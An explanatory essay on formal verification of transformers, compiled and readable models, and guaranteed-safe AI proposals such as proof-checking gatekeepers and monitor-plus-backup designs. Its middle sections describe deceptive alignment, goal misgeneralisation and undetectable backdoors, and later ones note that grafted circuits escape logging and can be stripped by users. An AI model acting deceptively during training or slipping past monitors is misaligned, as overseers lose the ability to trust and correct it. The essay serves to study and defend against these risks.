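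No improvement to the model checker could make it succeed on every program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one text. The proof turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. For $x\cdot y=z$, the program accepts only texts in which the number of x's times the number of y's equals the number of z's. An algorithm that could always determine whether such programs accept a text could therefore determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do that. Nor can any algorithm always determine whether two programs are equivalent, because comparing a program with one that rejects every text would show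 whether the first accepts any.

### The program and the network that runs it

A proof that a C-RASP program is correct does not guarantee that a network running it is correct, because the program counts exactly and the network has to round. Suppose a network runs the bracket program and stores its counts in BF16, which cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. If a text has 257 opening brackets followed by 256 closing ones, both counts would be stored as 256, and the network would wrongly accept the text.

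*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers with fixed precision can express only part of C-RASP. Yang and colleagues show that this restriction makes verification possible in principle, because two different programs in the restricted language must disagree on some text whose length is at most exponential in the size of the programs. But testing every text up to that length is infeasible in practice. Jiang and colleagues also point out that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised transformers, so a proof about a program doesn't automatically apply to a trained network.

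Verifiers that work directly on networks have a similar problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that many assume exact arithmetic, while a network's output can depend on the software and the order of additions. If a proof leaves only a tiny margin, rounding could push the real output over the limit. A proof can account for rounding, as Sah's error bounds for grafted arithmetic circuits do in 32-bit arithmetic.

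Another approach is to compare the network directly with a program. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a small circuit from a transformer makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated set. *BlockCert* (2025) works at a larger scale but guarantees less. It replaces each block of the language model TinyLlama with a more structured version, then uses a computer-checked theorem to calculate a limit on the total error from the error of each block. Because the block errors are measured rather than proved, the limit might not hold for inputs that behave differently from those measured.

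### Understanding makes proofs shorter

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers by gradient descent to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so they could calculate each network's exact accuracy by trying them all.

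They also found that the networks do this by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

Some of this knowledge allows a much shorter proof. For these one-layer networks, it is enough to check simpler inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For instance, to prove that the network is right on 5, 9, 2, 7, they need to check only inputs made from 9, 7 and 5, and inputs made from 9, 7 and 2. The table shows the average accuracy that each kind of proof guarantees:

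| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2 |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees almost as much. The third guarantees much less because it replaces parts of the network with simple approximations and has to assume the worst case for the leftover errors. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle for larger networks. For example, if ten successive steps could each magnify a value by 10% too much, a proof would have to allow for a total factor of 2.6, even if the errors nearly always cancelled in practice.

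These results suggest that a proof depends on what people know about the mechanism, rather than on how the weights were found. Compiled networks should be especially suitable for proofs, since the compiler supplies an explanation for all but a few of the weights. A random-feature model would probably be much less suitable, because the ridge formula doesn't describe more simply what thousands of features compute together.

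*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later work reached useful guarantees for transformers that perform modular addition or other group operations, and that the main bottleneck is having to write each proof by hand. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that these methods still work only on small models.

### Trust in the features

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a random-feature model can contain hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection of its weights will reveal.

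An auditor can use the ridge equations to check the readout weights, but not whether the features are trustworthy. A customer who doesn't trust the developer should therefore control, or at least be able to verify, the source of the random numbers used to generate the features.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Every proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. People can write down that an output stays below a limit, that it never falls when a certain input rises, or that two programs accept the same texts, but they can also get such statements wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe one of their languages as texts with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed for it accepts texts with at least as many b's as a's. This may be only a slip in the appendix, but if somebody used that program as the specification, Kind2 could correctly prove a candidate equivalent to it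 even though the candidate accepts the wrong texts.

When a goal is broad, people often have to prove something much narrower. The competition's safeNLP benchmark was partly inspired by a European law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Its designers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generated variations of each one, and used a language model to turn every variation into 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing the numbers for each question's variations and asked whether a small classifier would recognise every point in the box as that kind of question. A second set of boxes came from medical queries.

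The two best tools proved the property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, though some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A new wording of the question could fall outside the verified boxes. The chatbot could also recognise the question and still give a false answer.

Honesty is even harder to verify. Proving that a language model is honest would require defining, for every possible conversation, which of its outputs are assertions and which assertions contradict what the model represents as true. Nobody can yet write either definition in terms of weights and tokens. Even robustness has no agreed definition for text, as Jiang and colleagues point out. For images, it can mean that small changes to the pixels don't change the label, but adding the word "not" to a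 sentence is a small change that should usually change the answer.

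## Arguments for and against these methods as a route to safer AI

Some models are short enough that a person can check every decision by reading them, although nobody can yet define honesty precisely enough to prove that a model is honest. One argument for transparent AI is that people should use such short models wherever a mistake could ruin someone's life.

### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

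Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made this case for decisions about bail, parole and medicine. Rudin objects to the usual alternative, which is to keep an opaque model and build a second one to explain it. If the second model always matched the first, it could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. Heatmaps can also look essentially the same for different labels, as one network's did for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on a single picture of a dog.

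Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. An algorithm called CORELS found three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, that are as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can apply them without a computer and see that they leave out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

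The argument relies on readable models being about as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin says this is often true when the data come as meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. In a project on New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed data errors that the team could then fix.

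Unlike X-rays and ECGs, though, bail records and grid inspections are structured data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. On ECGs, however, Forward Projection was much less accurate than backpropagation and still hard to interpret.

Rudin's argument also concerns the finished model, regardless of how it was trained. CORELS, for example, finds its rules by search. A ridge readout on a million random features, though fitted by formula, would fail Rudin's standard as badly as a deep network would. The argument does support the two-weight delivery model and other short formulas with named inputs.

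### Goals that training selects

A second argument is that when training searches for weights that score well, it may select a model with an aim of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) raise this worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead fits this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't, even though somebody optimised its shape to keep water in.

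If training produces an optimiser, the optimiser's objective has to match the intended one only on the training examples. Suppose an agent learns to solve mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. In the most worrying case, called deceptive alignment, a capable model does what its trainers want during training because that serves a different objective.

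Ridge regression has a single best solution, so we might hope it avoids this problem. We can test that by fitting a model to imitate someone who walks towards doors in a corridor. The model has two features. The first, $d$, is 1 if the door is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The second, $r$, comes from a colour sensor and is 2 or −2 depending on the side of the nearest red object. The target is $d$, since the person always walks to the door.

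Every door in the training data is red and is the nearest red object, so $r=2d$. Any weights with $w_d+2w_r=1$ therefore fit perfectly. With a very small penalty, the ridge formula picks the smallest such weights, which are $w_d=0.2$ and $w_r=0.4$. Now put a blue door on the left and a red chair on the right. The output is

$$0.2\times(-1)+0.4\times2=0.6$$

which is positive, so the model walks to the chair.

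Having a unique optimum didn't help because the data were ambiguous. The penalty favoured the feature with the larger values, though nobody intended it to choose the goal. One advantage of the formula here is that a reader can see the large weight on "red" before a blue door appears. If the features were random mixtures of $d$ and $r$, the model could make the same mistake without any single weight revealing it.

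This imitator only adds two numbers, so it is not an optimiser, and in a real maze it would walk into walls. A route-finder could fix that. The features of each possible move would be how much closer the move brings the agent to a door and to a red object, and the agent would take the highest-scoring move. The system would then search for routes according to an objective fitted by ridge regression, and that objective could again favour red objects. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building the search in by hand might reduce some of the risks. People would at least know that the system searches and where to find its objective.

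Fixed features protect against learned goals more than convexity does. A readout can only add up what its features supply, so it can't add a planning procedure that they lack, and a random network is unlikely to contain a planner by chance. In the extreme case, a model that learns the output for every input separately can never be an optimiser, according to Hubinger and colleagues. Solving by formula also never runs a half-trained model, so the model can't behave well during training to influence what it becomes, unless people later refit it on data it helped to produce.

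This protection probably has a price. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate why with a rough calculation, in which one unit of effort halves the number of strategies still under consideration. Training has $P$ units to divide among $N$ kinds of situation. It can also spend $f(x)$ units on building a search procedure that adds $x$ units in every situation. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

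Suppose $P$ is 1,000 units, divided equally among situations. Building a search procedure uses 500 of them but adds the equivalent of 20 units to each situation. With ten situations, each gets 100 units without the procedure and 70 with it. With a hundred situations, each gets 10 without it and 25 with it. So a method that can't learn to search may fall behind as its tasks become more varied.

Critics also suspect that predicting people well may require something like human judgement, including motives. A model fitted by formula could predict people well only if its fixed features already supplied much of that judgement, and then the fact that they were fixed would no longer be reassuring. Fixed features are therefore likely to offer the most protection in models too weak to be very dangerous.

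The worry applies in full to evolution strategies, because they select weights by score. A compiled network has whatever objective its program has. A network that GPT-6 Astra writes could reflect Astra's objectives, which gradient descent shaped, so somebody would have to read the new network's weights.

### What a safety guarantee requires

Some researchers want proof that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three parts that such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

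Safety guarantees backed by proofs don't depend on how people built the AI system, and they can hold even if nobody can interpret it. For example, an opaque planner could propose a schedule for a power grid together with a proof that no line exceeds its limit. A small program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the planner. On this view, there is no need to replace gradient descent.

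People do have to trust the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable if possible. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, this bound is only about 37% after 1,000 steps. A forecaster with named terms, like the ones Gauthier and colleagues fitted by formula, could be a useful part of a world model because experts could at least inspect its terms.

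Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want more than transparent neural networks. They predict that powerful verified systems "will generally not be neural networks", because language models look too messy inside to verify. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm and write it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares having AI write the code to asking a scientist who has found a new way to steer a rocket to program it instead of flying it.

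*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a similar comparison to show the idea's limits. A physicist could program a rocket's steering, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. The handwriting network that Claude built modestly supports this conjecture, since Claude wrote down a visual skill, though not a very accurate version of it.

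Proofs about ordinary code have advanced quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models produced provably correct programs for 26.8% of the tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports 95.0% for GPT-5.4 on 423 of these tasks, although it used a different subset and allowed library search and repeated attempts. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging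 app Signal down to the machine instructions.

The plan to apply such proofs to AI agents has gone less well. In *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the British research agency ARIA announced that it would work towards a "gatekeeper" AI to keep other AI agents within agreed limits. By May 2026, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now focuses on verification tools, starting with cybersecurity.

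Dalrymple, who launched the programme, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* that it now aims to treat an unsafe AI like uranium, keeping it in a containment vessel and letting out only products that carry proofs. Dalrymple estimates that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify tightly enough to have a single right answer. The products could include small neural networks that each do one job. Compiled and AI-written networks are best suited to this role because they are often small and come with a stated plan.

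Some objections to provable safety come from logic. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on what any sound verification system can prove, however much computing power it has, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. These limits matter less if a gatekeeper may reject safe programs that it can't certify. The limits then don't cause it to approve unsafe programs, but it may block a good deal of useful work.

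### If the transparent option is weaker

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton used examples from chess, Go, speech and vision to argue that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. By this argument, compiled programs and hand-picked polynomial terms will help at first and then hold a system back. For a similar reason, ARIA dropped a plan for specialised machine learning, for which it had set aside £18 million. It expected general frontier models to gain many of the same abilities anyway, as it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

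Sutton's argument supports general methods that make good use of more computation, not gradient descent in particular. Random features with a ridge readout are general, since they build in very little human knowledge, but they have trouble using more computation well. Doubling the data multiplies the work of exact kernel regression by about eight, while it only about doubles the work of a pass of gradient descent. Random features need less computation than exact kernel regression, but the proved limits on fixed features apply to them. A better method without gradients could still appear, though none has come close to matching a frontier model.

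If the transparent option stays weaker, a developer who adopts it will lose ground to rivals who don't, and the most capable systems will be as opaque as before. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this by mandating that all powerful hardware require proofs. That would need international cooperation, but Dalrymple no longer thinks governments and companies will agree to slow down and use AI only in approved ways.

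A more practical reply is that the transparent part of a system needn't be the capable part. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a backup system that has to meet only a small core of safety rules. Ammann proposes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

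$$\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=40\text{ metres}$$

to stop. A monitor could hand control to the backup whenever the clear road ahead falls to 50 metres, and the backup would simply brake. An opaque network could do the rest of the driving. The proof would still depend on the distance sensor and the road surface. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 1 metre per second every second, the car would need 200 metres.

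Such a component can be valuable even if it is less accurate than a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in a million times. Two networks trained on the same data are likely to fail on some of the same inputs. A monitor calculated from the laws of motion should fail for different reasons than a trained network, although fog could blind the sensors of both.

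The car works as an example because the danger is easy to measure and braking is usually safe. A language model can fall back on refusing to answer, but recognising a dangerous answer about chemistry may take much of the knowledge needed to write it. A weak monitor would miss too many dangerous answers, even if it were easy to read.

### Why put a known program in a network?

The braking rule doesn't need a neural network, and neither does any other job that already has a program. There are three main reasons to put the program into weights anyway.

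One argument for compiling a circuit into a model is speed, because the circuit runs with the rest of the model, with no need to stop and call an outside program. But Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the massively parallel hardware used for AI can also run verified code efficiently. Percepta's interpreter is many thousands of times slower than an ordinary processor running the same program. The network is likely to save time only on very short calculations, where calling an outside program takes longer than the calculation itself.

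Another reason is that gradient descent can train a network further. For safety, this is mostly a disadvantage. A proof applies to particular weights, so it may no longer hold after a single update. The first update also ruined most of the game-playing networks that language models had written. Developers could freeze the circuit and train only the model around it. The proof would still hold, but the surrounding model might learn to ignore the circuit or misread its results.

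The third reason is that the program is part of the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run it without an internet connection or a separate tool. However, a call to an outside program leaves a record, and an operator can block it or limit what the program may do. A circuit inside the weights runs without a separate call that could be recorded, blocked or limited. Sah's warning about hidden harmful circuits therefore applies here. Safety circuits are also exposed, because if an inspector can find a grafted circuit by looking for isolated blocks of weights, a user who wants to remove it can find it the same way.

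When the program is already known, ordinary code is usually the safer choice because it is easier to read and restrict, and the tools for proving its properties are far more advanced than those for networks.

### Who has backed these methods

No major AI developer, public funder or regulator appears to have backed any of these methods on safety grounds. The Loughborough team comes closest, presenting its prototype as a blueprint for transparent AI. OpenAI and Guide Labs have invested in more readable models, but they train those models by gradient descent.

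Most funding for provable safety goes to other methods. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on turning parts of what a model has learned into verified code. The field of guaranteed safe AI has the equivalent of only 10 to 100 full-time researchers, according to Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*.

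Readable models are also harder to profit from. Rudin notes that a company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but has no clear way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin sees policy as the only solution. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, quoted by Guillaud, suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Under such a law, a short list of rules could replace COMPAS. Large language models wouldn't be affected, because no interpretable model performs as well as they do.
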